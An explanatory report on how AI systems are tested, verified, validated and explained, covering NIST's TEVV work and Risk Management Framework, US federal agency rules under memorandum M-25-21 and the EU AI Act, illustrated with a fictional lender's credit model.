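# Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation of AI Systems, and the Use of Explanations as Evidence

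## What do testing, evaluation, verification, validation and explanation mean?

Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the work of finding out whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system does what people need it to do, and recording the findings so that others can rely on them. Engineers did this kind of work on bridges, medicines and ordinary software long before they did it on AI. It is harder with AI because nobody can inspect the millions or billions of numbers inside a large model one at a time, and because a system that performs well this year may do worse next year as the world around it changes.

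Organisations that use AI also produce explanations, which are accounts of how a system behaves or why it gave a particular answer. For example, a bank tells a customer why it refused a loan, or a diagnostic tool highlights the part of a scan that triggered an alert. Companies offer both test results and explanations as evidence about their systems, and the two are easy to confuse. A test can show how often a system is right without showing why it produced any single output. Even when an explanation accurately describes what caused an output, that output can still be wrong.

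### The four terms

People often use the four words in TEVV as if they were synonyms. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has tried to distinguish them. Its *Outline* (2025), a plan for an international standard on TEVV, arranges the terms in a hierarchy.

Evaluation is the broadest of these terms and covers any determination, in numbers or words, of how far something meets a set of criteria, so long as the evaluator defines the criteria and documents the method. Verification and validation are evaluations with different goals. Verification checks whether a system meets the specification its builders worked to, while validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. Testing is a method of evaluation that uses a strictly specified, repeatable procedure to measure defined characteristics, such as the number of questions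 in a fixed dataset that a system answers correctly. Evaluators can use tests, interviews, surveys or document reviews to verify or validate a system, so "tested and validated" refers to a method and a goal rather than two successive steps.

The definitions of verification and validation come from ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management, and will probably not change much. But the scheme as a whole is still provisional. NIST listed the TEVV document as a draft outline at the end of July 2026, and in August it again asked for comments on the meaning of all four words when it published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for building assessments. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation set" to mean data for tuning a model during development, which has little to do with validation in NIST's sense.

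### A lender's credit model

Imagine a lender that makes small personal loans online. (The lender and all its numbers are fictional.) It buys a credit model from a software company. The model uses each applicant's income, existing debts, missed payments, length of credit history and time at the current address to estimate the probability that the applicant will default within a year. The lender refuses anyone whose estimate exceeds 10%. The software company is the system's provider, the lender is its deployer, and each applicant is an affected person, someone about whom the lender uses the model's output to make a decision.

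Before it signs a contract, the lender compares three products. It reads the documentation, asks its loan officers what they need and talks to each provider's customers. This comparison counts as an evaluation if the lender uses written criteria and records its method, even though it has not run any tests.

To test the model, an analyst takes 20,000 past loans that the provider did not use to build it. She pairs loans that defaulted with loans that borrowers repaid, and calculates the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the defaulted loan the higher risk. Random guessing would score about 50%, and a perfect model would score 100%. A second analyst with the same loans and instructions would get the same percentage.

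A repeatable score still depends on the procedure that produced it. In a pilot, NIST (2025) scored AI applications for validity and reliability on a ten-point risk scale, where higher is worse. A meal-planning application scored 6.30 on a fixed list of prompts, 3.39 when people deliberately tried to break it, and 2.80 when testers used it to plan a meal. An application that answered questions about television series showed the opposite pattern, scoring 2.29 on the fixed prompts and 4.29 in ordinary use. The pilot was small, but its results give little reason to think that a fixed list of prompts reliably overstates risk.

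Verification checks the model against the lender's contract, which requires it to rank at least 80% of pairs correctly, answer within two seconds, and take neither sex nor nationality as an input. The provider finds that the model ranks 84% of pairs correctly and answers in half a second, and neither attribute is on the list of inputs, so the model passes.

The lender then tries to validate the model, which it wanted in order to reach first-time borrowers. The 20,000 past loans all went to people with at least three years of credit history, because those were the only customers it had. So it makes loans to 600 first-time borrowers regardless of the model's estimates, waits a year and repeats the count of pairs. The result is 53%, barely better than a coin flip. The model gives almost everyone without a credit history the same estimate.

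The system passes verification but fails validation, because the provider built what the contract described and the contract was wrong. More verification would not have exposed the mistake, since verification only checks the system against the specification. This is why NIST makes knowledge of the use case and its context a precondition for validation but not for verification. NIST also points out that usually the developer understands the model but seldom sees how customers will use it, while the customer knows the setting but lacks the technical insight. So even when a provider gives assurance that its product meets the specification, the deployer still needs to check that the product suits its intended use.

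In the lender's case, the two companies rewrite the specification, and the provider rebuilds the model using data that includes first-time borrowers. The new version passes both checks, and the lender starts using it.

### What makes a finding evidence

ISO 9000 defines validation as confirmation "through the provision of objective evidence", a phrase that NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) repeats. The phrase leaves open what counts as evidence. For TEVV, evidence requires a claim, an observation that would be less likely if the claim were false, and a recipient who can check it.

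The first two requirements are familiar from law and from logic. Under Rule 401 in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2011), evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact more or less probable, and if that fact matters to the case. Philosophers who study evidence put the same idea in terms of probability. On the approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes, how far an observation supports a hypothesis depends on how likely the hypothesis makes that observation. Bayes' theorem turns this into arithmetic:

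odds after the finding = odds before it × P(finding if the claim is true) / P(finding if the claim is false)

Suppose a lender starts at even odds on the claim that the credit model ranks borrowers well enough. A good model would pass the provider's test 95% of the time and an inadequate one 10% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds by 9.5, which raises the lender's confidence from 50% to about 90%. Now suppose the provider had trained the model on the same loans it later used for the test. A model can do well on cases it was trained on, so even an inadequate one might pass 90% of the time. The multiplier drops to 95/90, or about 1.06, and the lender's confidence should rise only from 50% to about 51%, even though the certificate would look the same.

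This is why the recipient matters, although neither Rule 401 nor Bayes' theorem mentions one. A lender that cannot find out where the test loans came from cannot tell whether the multiplier is 9.5 or 1.06. NIST accordingly wants evaluators to document what they could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are, and why they made their choices. It also treats results as time-bound, so the record should include the date.

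### What counts as an explanation

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), defines an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. The definition is deliberately broad, so an explanation need not be correct or even intelligible to count as one. The report sets separate principles for those qualities.

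The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) make a finer distinction in a technical specification on explainability. An explanation expresses either a rationale or a justification in a form that humans can understand. A rationale identifies what affected the decision, while a justification identifies what would be sufficient for the decision, whatever actually affected it. Suppose the lender writes to an applicant that her debts are too high for her income. The letter gives a rationale if her debts pushed her estimate past 10%. It gives a justification if her short time at her current address pushed the estimate past 10%, but her debts would have been reason enough to refuse her. She can't tell from the letter which of the two she has received.

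Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Many papers call this "faithfulness", and Phillips and colleagues call it "explanation accuracy". ISO/IEC accept that an explanation for an end user may put comprehension ahead of fidelity, for instance by picking out the inputs that the person can control. That seems reasonable in a letter of advice, but it is a weakness in anything that a court or an auditor is supposed to rely on.

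Explanations also differ in scope and origin. A local explanation covers one output, such as a single refusal, and a global explanation covers the behaviour of the whole model. Some models are simple enough to serve as their own explanation. A regression, for example, multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its list of weights is a global explanation, and applying those weights to one applicant's figures gives a local one. ISO/IEC note that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible, even when it is open to inspection. For complex models, engineers generally use post hoc explanations, which they produce after the model is finished, often with separate software that feeds it chosen inputs and records the outputs. A post hoc explanation can misdescribe how the model works even when the model's prediction about the applicant is correct. Researchers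 disagree about whether good predictions require accepting this risk. Some hold that simple models are less accurate, but the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose work Phillips and colleagues cite, argues that in many cases they are not.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, instead distinguishes process-based from outcome-based explanations in *What goes into an explanation?*, its guidance for organisations that make decisions with AI. A process-based explanation demonstrates good governance in how an organisation designed and used a system, while an outcome-based explanation clarifies the result of a particular decision. The ICO applies this distinction to six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Our lender would give an outcome-based rationale explanation by telling an applicant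 why it refused her, and a process-based safety and performance explanation by telling her how it had checked the model's accuracy.

But the second of these is largely a report of TEVV, even though it is called an explanation. The ICO uses "explanation" broadly enough to include test evidence, whereas ISO/IEC classify the general disclosure of information about a system as transparency rather than explainability. A company that says its AI is "explained" may therefore mean that it can account for individual outputs, or only that it has published its procedures.

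### Who asks, and for what

Recipients need different evidence depending on what they can do with it. A developer can change the model, so they need to know what is causing its errors. Details of the system's internal workings help with this but would confuse most applicants. A deployer needs to know whether the system suits its own customers and when staff should overrule it. One person may need both general and specific answers. ISO/IEC give the example of a judge who must decide whether to use a risk-scoring system for bail at all, and who later wants to know how reliable a particular defendant's score is.

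The affected person asks why the decision went against them. According to the ICO, they can use the answer to challenge the decision if the reasoning looks flawed, or to change something and do better next time. Neither use obviously requires a full account of the model. The law firm Debevoise argues in *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) that someone refused a mortgage needs to know the main factors behind the refusal, not the exact weight of every factor, which a human loan officer could not supply either. The comparison is reasonable, but it assumes that the main factors given to the applicant are the true ones.

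An outside auditor checks whether the records support the provider's and deployer's claims. A regulator checks whether the system meets legal requirements. Both need evidence they can check independently, and they usually care more about thousands of decisions than about a single one.

### Three questions that come apart

These requests raise three questions: does the system work, whom does it harm, and why did it produce a particular output? Suppose the lender, now using its rebuilt model, makes small loans to 1,100 applicants regardless of the model's recommendation, to learn whether the people it normally turns away would repay. A hundred default and 1,000 repay. The model would have refused 70 of the defaulters and approved 935 of those who repaid. These results meet the lender's own standards for whether the model works.

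Of the 1,000 who repaid, 900 were employees and 100 were self-employed. The model would have refused 45 of the employees (5%) and 20 of the self-employed (20%). Self-employed people who repaid were therefore four times as likely to be refused as employees who repaid, but the overall figure of 935 does not show this difference.

One of those 20 is a freelance designer. The model put her risk of default at 13%, and the lender explained that with average debts her estimate would have been 7%, well under the limit. Assuming this is exactly how the model behaves, the explanation is correct. But she repaid the loan, so the refusal was, in hindsight, a mistake. Phillips and colleagues draw this general distinction between the accuracy of an explanation and the accuracy of a decision. She also could not learn about the gap between 5% and 20% from her explanation, since an employee with heavy debts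 could receive an identical letter. Knowing about the gap, in turn, would not tell her why the model turned her down.

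## What do the voluntary frameworks ask organisations to show?

The lender found the gap between employees and the self-employed only because someone thought to look for it. Voluntary frameworks are mostly lists of things to look for. Organisations adopt them by choice or because a customer insists.

The main American voluntary framework is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023. It divides the work into four functions: Govern (who is responsible), Map (what the system is for and what could go wrong), Measure (how serious the risks are) and Manage (what to do about them). NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions for each function, and most of the requests for evidence are in its *Measure* chapter. NIST was updating the framework in July 2026 and planned to revise the Playbook after that, so the details may change.

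### The claims in MEASURE

MEASURE 2, the longest part of the chapter, has thirteen entries. Each amounts to a claim that an organisation should be able to support.

| Entry | The claim | Some of the evidence NIST suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | The organisation has documented its test sets, metrics and tools | Data sheets for datasets, summary cards for models |
| 2.2 | Tests on people protect them and represent the relevant population | Informed consent, comparison of intended and actual users |
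| 2.3 | The system performs well in conditions like those of its use | Error rates in the setting of use, a record of how the test differed from it |
| 2.4 | The organisation monitors the system in production | Comparison of live results with earlier tests |
| 2.5 | The system is valid and reliable, within known limits | Confidence intervals, checks that proxies measure what they stand for |
| 2.6 | The system is safe enough and can fail safely | Stress tests, rehearsed plans for incidents |
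| 2.7 | The system can withstand attacks and recover from them | Exercises in which testers attack it, time taken to get past its defences |
| 2.8 | The organisation has examined risks to transparency and accountability | Audit logs, counts of overrides and complaints |
| 2.9 | The organisation can explain the model and interpret its outputs | Tests of the explanations themselves |
| 2.10 | The organisation has examined risks to privacy | Measures of how easily someone could identify a person in the data |
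| 2.11 | The organisation has evaluated fairness and bias | Error rates for different groups |
| 2.12 | The organisation has assessed the environmental impact | Estimates of energy use, water use and emissions |
| 2.13 | The organisation's TEVV methods are effective | Reviews of whether the metrics find errors and risks |

The lender would have caught its first mistake by following some of these entries. Under 2.3, NIST warns that tests on a fixed dataset can only predict a system's effects from an approximation of how people will use it, and suggests writing down the differences between the test and the real setting. The lender tested the model on 20,000 loans to people with at least three years of credit history, but wanted to use it for people with none. Noting that difference in one line of a document could have exposed the problem before anyone signed a contract.

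Entry 2.5 covers construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it stands in for. Developers often measure something they can observe in place of something they can't, such as honesty or "hireability" (both NIST's examples). The lender cares about whether borrowers repay, but the model predicts default within a year, so a borrower who stops paying in month thirteen counts as a success. This doesn't matter for six-month loans, but with three-year loans the model could score very well while the lender has a lot of bad debt.

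Entry 2.6 asks for evidence that a system can fail safely, particularly when it is used beyond the limits of its knowledge. The first version of the credit model gave almost every first-time borrower the same estimate, when a safer system would have flagged those applications and passed them to a loan officer.

In MEASURE 1, which deals with choosing what to measure, NIST suggests that organisations record the metrics they considered but didn't use, and justify leaving any risk unmeasured. The provider's test discussed earlier shows why this is especially useful. A good model passes it 95% of the time and an inadequate one 10% of the time, so a single pass raised the lender's confidence from 50% to about 90%. But the provider might have run ten independent tests like this and reported only one that the model passed. An inadequate model would pass at least one with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or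 about 65%, and a good model would almost certainly do so. The multiplier then falls from 9.5 to about 1.5, so the lender's confidence should rise only to about 61%. The lender can't make this correction unless it knows about the other nine tests.

MEASURE sets no pass marks, so NIST leaves organisations to decide what performance and what differences between groups are acceptable, in line with their own policies, the law and ethical standards. The lender's model would have refused 5% of the employees who repaid and 20% of the self-employed people who repaid. If the lender had decided beforehand to tolerate a gap of 20 percentage points, it could report that this 15-point gap was within limits. An organisation that follows MEASURE fully has therefore shown, at most, that it meets standards it chose for itself. This is still useful, because outsiders can object to a limit once it is in writing,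 and NIST also wants people who didn't build the system to help assess it.

### Explanations need evidence too

Two of the entries mention explanations. Entry 2.8 is mostly about record-keeping. NIST suggests that organisations keep audit logs, count how often staff override the system, track complaints and response times, and document who decided to release the system. These records can be ambiguous. If loan officers overrule the credit model in only 1% of cases, the model may be nearly always right, or the officers may have stopped checking.

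In the same entry, NIST suggests testing explanations on different audiences, including the people the decisions affect, and making sure the explanations enable recourse, meaning a way to contest or correct a decision. For the lender, this would involve finding out whether applicants can use a refusal letter to spot a mistake in their file.

Entry 2.9 is more technical. NIST distinguishes between transparency ("what happened"), explainability ("how" the system made a decision) and interpretability ("why" it made that decision and what that means to the user). Explainability and interpretability are hard to separate in practice, since "your debts pushed your estimate over 10%" seems to cover both. NIST recommends using models that are explainable by design where possible, such as decision trees and linear models. It also suggests explaining systems in various ways, such as ranking the inputs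 by importance or extracting a simpler model from a complex one.

NIST then warns that explanations "may not accurately summarize complex systems" and recommends testing them for fidelity, consistency, robustness and interpretability. A second, overlapping list adds ambiguity, interactivity and resistance to manipulation. NIST doesn't define most of these properties in the entry or specify how much of each is enough, but the freelance designer's refusal suggests what the tests could involve.

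Fidelity is the most basic of them. The lender told the designer that with average debts her estimate would have been 7% instead of 13%. An analyst can check local fidelity by putting her application through the model again with average debts and seeing whether the estimate is 7%. To check global fidelity, the analyst would test a claim about the whole model, such as "debts matter more than time at the current address", on thousands of applications.

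To test consistency, the analyst could look for applicants with almost identical files and check whether they received the same reasons. To test robustness, the analyst could change the designer's income by a trivial amount and see whether the main reason changes from her debts to her address. If it does, the designer would be unwise to rely on the letter and spend a year paying off her debts.

Someone may also deliberately make an explanation misleading. If the model relies heavily on applicants' addresses and the provider knows that the lender would object, the provider could build the system so that the explanation software attributes decisions to debts instead. NIST advises organisations to protect the development process against people "gaming explanation processes". Its reading list for the entry includes a 2020 paper by Dylan Slack and colleagues on how to fool LIME and SHAP, two popular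 explanation methods.

NIST also asks for feedback from users and from people the system might affect on whether explanations are accurate, clear and understandable. Applicants can judge well whether a letter is clear but not whether it is accurate, because they can't see the model and may well prefer a fluent false explanation to a clumsy true one. If a company reports that 90% of its users found the explanations accurate, it has measured how convincing they are. To measure fidelity, it has to test the explanations against the model.

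Entry 2.9 also calls for error rates across demographic groups. This is a little confusing because error rates are test results and don't explain any single output.

### Building a test around its purpose

In its draft TEVV-Athlon framework, published in August 2026, NIST starts from the organisation's objectives rather than a long list of suggested actions, which can easily turn into a box-ticking exercise. NIST describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment, intended for anything from simple statistical models to AI agents. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, the risk consultant Marks (2026) lists the stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate".

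The method produces a TEVV-Athlon, an assessment that puts a system through a set of Events and Tools. These generate data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. In the lender's case, the first stage would be to write down its objective, which is to lend to more first-time borrowers without more defaults. In the second, the lender would decide what to measure and how. Its Blocks might include accuracy for people with no credit history and the way loan officers respond to the model's advice. It might choose a year-long trial with 600 first-time borrowers as an Event, and a questionnaire for loan officers as a Tool. In the third stage it would run the assessment, and in the fourth it would ask what conclusions the results support. A good result from a year of low unemployment, for example, would be weak evidence about how the model would perform in a recession.

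According to Marks, the draft warns about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being useful once it becomes a target. If the lender pays its provider a bonus for ranking past loans correctly, the provider will work on that, and the improvement may not carry over to new customers. NIST recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation, including real-world tests.

Marks considers the framework's flexibility a strength, and worries that compliance departments will standardise it into another checklist. That seems likely. But flexibility also lets an organisation pick objectives it expects to meet. Two lenders could each complete a TEVV-Athlon on the same credit model and get results that nobody can compare.

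NIST had already tried combining tests in its pilot of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which produced the meal-planning scores. In its plan for the pilot, NIST (2024) argued that people use language models for so many purposes that comparing their answers with a "ground truth" is irrelevant for measuring accuracy and can't assess harm. This goes too far, since a fixed answer key can show whether a model gets its arithmetic right. The argument is more convincing for meal planning, where there is no single correct plan and a list of prompts can't show what people do with the advice. So the pilot added human testers to the fixed prompts. NIST suggested that testers who tried to break the applications could stand in for hostile users, and those who used them for ordinary tasks could stand in for innocent ones.

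The pilot reports its results as measurement trees. The lowest level holds individual observations, and each score above summarises the ones beneath it, so readers can trace the top score back to its sources. The rule for summarising can matter as much as the observations. The meal-planning application scored 6.30, 3.39 and 2.80 in the three kinds of test, where higher is worse. A plain average, which might suit someone choosing between products, would be about 4.2. Taking the worst score, which might suit someone looking for weak points, would give 6.3. Readers who have the whole tree can apply whichever rule they prefer.

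### What testing cannot deliver

Even an organisation that did all of this would not have proved that its system is safe. NIST acknowledges in its outline for a TEVV standard that formal verification of large models is "not generally achievable". Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification for every possible input. Without such a proof, evaluators must rely on samples, which are tiny compared with the number of possible situations. The lender's model has only five inputs, but if each could take 100 different values, there would be 100⁵, or ten billion, possible applications. The 20,000 past loans would cover at most two in every million. A chatbot has far more possible inputs because it accepts any text.

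This is why so many findings are probabilities. Suppose a system makes no serious errors in 3,000 randomly chosen test cases. A system that averages one serious error per 1,000 cases would have about a 5% chance of the same perfect score. So the result is good evidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, but it can't show that the rate is below one in 100,000. If a million people each use the system once a day, that is the difference between 1,000 serious errors a day and 10. NIST considers it probably impossible to be completely certain about some characteristics of systems based on large language models.

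Evaluation results also go out of date, because the environment changes and some systems continue to learn after release. NIST therefore asks evaluators to document how they expect the applicability of their results to change, and suggests continuous or regular re-evaluation where the objectives require it.

Some limits of TEVV come from its objectives. NIST accepts that TEVV may never fully address heavily debated aims, such as some related to ethical behaviour. Other aims involve a trade-off. An evaluator can measure user satisfaction through narrow metrics that a computer checks automatically, or can leave the concept broad and survey users. The narrow metrics are more reliable, meaning that they give more consistent results, but they may miss much of what people mean by satisfaction. An objective can also be so narrow that the answer is misleading. NIST gives the example of an organisation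 that tests the security of its model but ignores the infrastructure around it, and so learns little about the security of the system.

NIST's response to these problems relies heavily on documentation, and it expects reports on AI to discuss methods at greater length than reports in other fields. In July 2026 it also issued draft templates for public documentation (NIST AI 300-1). Better documentation can stop readers from concluding that a system has no failures because testing found none, though it doesn't make the sample any larger.

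### The argument over a general standard

NIST plans to submit its TEVV text to the committee that represents the United States in ISO/IEC's work on AI. If ISO/IEC take it up, NIST will have no more influence over the final standard than a typical contributor. NIST has decided that the text should help people design evaluations but not prescribe particular methods, because it thinks the field is changing too quickly for that.

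TechNet (2025), an association of technology chief executives, welcomed this decision in its comments. Its members build and use AI, so they have an interest in avoiding mandatory tests. But there is a good independent argument against such tests, which is that a compulsory benchmark could be obsolete by the time a standards committee agreed on it. Evaluation methods are also immature. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice seeking comments by the end of March 2026 on a separate draft, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

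Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, agrees that the standard should avoid prescribing methods. However, its *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025) objects that NIST's draft treats all evaluation as TEVV, when people evaluate AI in several traditions. For example, benchmarks compare models with each other, while safety evaluations put systems under hostile or high-risk conditions.

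This is partly a dispute about words, since NIST's definition of evaluation is broad enough to include both models and systems. But someone can usefully test a model before anyone has decided what system to build with it, just as they can measure the strength of an I-beam before anyone has planned a bridge. A researcher comparing forty models on algebra may have no customer, specification or intended use in mind. A standard that starts from an organisation's objectives would fit her work awkwardly, even if its definitions cover it. Hugging Face also asks for case studies and worked methods, including ways to detect contamination, the leaking of test questions into a model's training data.

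The examples would help, because a standard that prescribes no methods is hard to fail. A buyer who hears that a provider followed it can infer that the provider thought about its objectives and kept written records. The buyer still has to read the results to find out whether the model works.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

NIST publishes its drafts and warns commenters that the Freedom of Information Act applies to their submissions. The White House has disclosed much less about its own voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models. It announced on 3 August 2026 that the framework was final, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would begin using it, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework concerns models' hacking capabilities, according to Stanciuc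 (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the White House now decides, with no outside oversight, whose models reach the market and which customers may use them. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure.

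Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of the withheld records. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July, another seven pages are a draft executive order, and the remaining 46 are messages to AI companies that identify "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release. These messages partly support Allen's point about customers, but they don't show that the government decides which models companies can release. The government withheld the records on national security and other grounds, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on those arguments by early November.

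Some secrecy is reasonable, because companies could train their models on the government's test questions if they were published, and detailed results might help attackers. Neither reason seems to apply to a general description of what the tests cover and what counts as a pass. Without that description, people outside the process can't tell what a model was tested on or what it had to do to pass, so a company's announcement that its model has passed the review is poor evidence for them.

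## Which testing requirements are legally or administratively binding?

MEASURE is voluntary, but other testing requirements are binding to different degrees. The European Union's AI Act is a law, and companies that break it risk fines. US federal agencies must follow instructions from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), but these create no rights for the public. US bank supervisors publish guidance that lacks the force of law, and banks mostly follow it because the same supervisors inspect them.

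### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), instructs agencies on AI they build, buy or use, except when it is a component of a national security system. Its strictest rules apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Intelligence agencies are exempt from these rules.

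Vought lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, immigration risk assessments, federal hiring and decisions about federal loans. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong in a particular case has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. A system can still be high-impact when a person makes the final decision. But the words "principal basis" leave some room for argument, since an official who reads a risk score alongside ten other documents can say the score was only one of many inputs.

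If a federal agency bought the lender's credit model to decide on its own small loans, it would have to carry out seven minimum practices, because loans are on the list.

Before deploying a model, the agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and prepare a plan for reducing the risks. Vendors often withhold their code, models and data, in which case the agency must use other methods, such as querying the system and observing its outputs, or giving the vendor evaluation data and getting the results back.

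An agency can learn a lot by querying a model. The first version of the credit model gave almost every first-time borrower the same estimate, and the agency could discover this in an afternoon by submitting a few hundred invented applications. To find out how often the model is right, it would need the files of real borrowers whose loans had already ended. It would also need to know whether the provider had trained the model on those loans, because if so, a pass would prove very little. Vought recommends checking for this, but only in a passage on procurement that encourages agencies to do so where practicable. Sending evaluation data to the vendor provides even weaker evidence, because the agency has to trust the vendor to run the test properly.

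How much an agency can see of an AI system it buys depends largely on the contract. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, covers 13 AI purchases by four agencies. It reports that none of the four systematically collected lessons from its purchases, so each was missing chances to learn which contract terms on testing or data rights had worked. All four agreed to change this.

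The second practice is an impact assessment, which the agency must complete before deployment and update periodically. For the credit model, it would cover what the agency expects to gain compared with its existing process, whether the data suit the purpose, how the model might affect privacy and civil rights, what it costs and when the agency will reassess it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk, who can sign despite the reviewer's objections.

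Third, the agency must monitor the model after deployment for poor performance and harm. Fourth, it must give the people who operate the model training specific to that system. Fifth, it must provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. Sixth, it must give people affected by a decision access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The last practice is to give users and the public a way to send feedback, and to take that feedback into account.

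The first three practices would provide most of the evidence about whether the model works. As in MEASURE, there is no minimum score. An agency could test the model on first-time borrowers, get 53%, record the result accurately and sign off on the risk, although it would have to defend that decision if asked.

Vought's memorandum also contains little about explanations, stating only that agencies' internal policies should aim for models that are "inherently more explainable, where possible". An applicant whom the agency refused could appeal, but none of the seven practices entitles her to know what influenced the model's estimate.

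### Pilots, waivers and shutdowns

An agency can avoid the minimum practices by running a pilot if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. People who interact with the AI should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. Vought does not say how large or long a pilot may be. The exemption is sensible in principle, because an agency often can't learn how a system performs in real use without using it, but it also means the first people subject to a new system may have the least protection.

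A chief AI officer can also waive individual practices for a specific system. The officer must first determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it, as far as the law allows.

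If a high-impact use does not meet the practices and no exception applies, the agency must safely stop using the AI. Agencies had 365 days to comply, until 3 April 2026.

Federal agencies' compliance plans had been patchy the previous autumn. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found about 20 plans, most of which described a process for granting waivers, but no agency said it had granted one.

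FedScoop contacted 28 agencies after the deadline. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very uneven results. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had the most to report, filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It withdrew four other uses from deployment. The Department of Labor said it had met every requirement and listed a single high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.

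Other agencies' answers didn't fully match their records. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory showed that the monitoring protocols were unfinished and nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department's two remaining high-impact uses had no information about an appeal process. The Environmental Protection Agency still had one deployed use that didn't meet all the requirements.

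Some agencies instead reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency with a records system. These decisions may well be right, since a general office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision. But reclassifying a system removes every duty to test it under the seven practices, so the written reason deserves as much attention as a test result. Energy also reported one of the few waivers, which excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos from independent review even though the department did not consider the tool high-impact.

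The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security neither replied nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their identity against a database. A partial shutdown had restricted Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was no excuse because the department had a year's notice.

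An agency that reported nothing may still have run the tests, and a completed inventory doesn't prove that the tests were any good. FedScoop could mostly check only whether agencies had reported doing the work. For the public, the difference between Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security is that one has published claims that somebody could investigate.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's requirements are more detailed, but the main ones don't apply yet. Most of the AI Act's testing duties apply to two groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI that serves as a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or lift, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an outside assessment. The second is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, exam scoring and border control. The European Commission's *AI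 Act* page gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example, so our lender's model would be high-risk if its provider sold it in the EU.

Most of the duties in Articles 9 to 15 fall on the provider. Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the life of the AI system. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, then reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider initially decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

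According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must also test the system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Setting these first prevents a provider from choosing ones that its results already meet. Suppose a provider decides that its model should refuse no more than 10% of the self-employed people who would repay. It tests the model on 100 of them, and will count the claim as shown only if a model with a true rate of exactly 10% would do as well by luck less than 5% of the time. Four wrongful refusals would pass, because such a model would make four or fewer about 2.4% of the time. Five would fail, because the chance of five or fewer is about 5.8%. A provider that saw five refusals and only then chose a limit of 6% on the observed rate could report a pass from the same data.

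The Act also allows tests in real-world conditions, but Article 60 limits them to six months, with one possible extension of six more. This makes it hard to test a model that predicts default within a year, because even an extended trial would cover the full year only for loans made on the first day.

Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and testing data. (The Act uses "validation data" in the machine-learning sense.) According to the law firm CMS, data governance practices must suit the system's intended purpose, and the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The lender's first 20,000 loans would not have met these criteria for first-time borrowers, because the data included none.

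Providers must examine their data for bias too, which can be difficult when they don't know who belongs to which group. The lender could compare employees with the self-employed because applicants state their jobs. It probably has no record of their ethnicity, and EU privacy law restricts collecting it. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be sufficient, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The amendments extend this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, but don't require bias checks in those cases.

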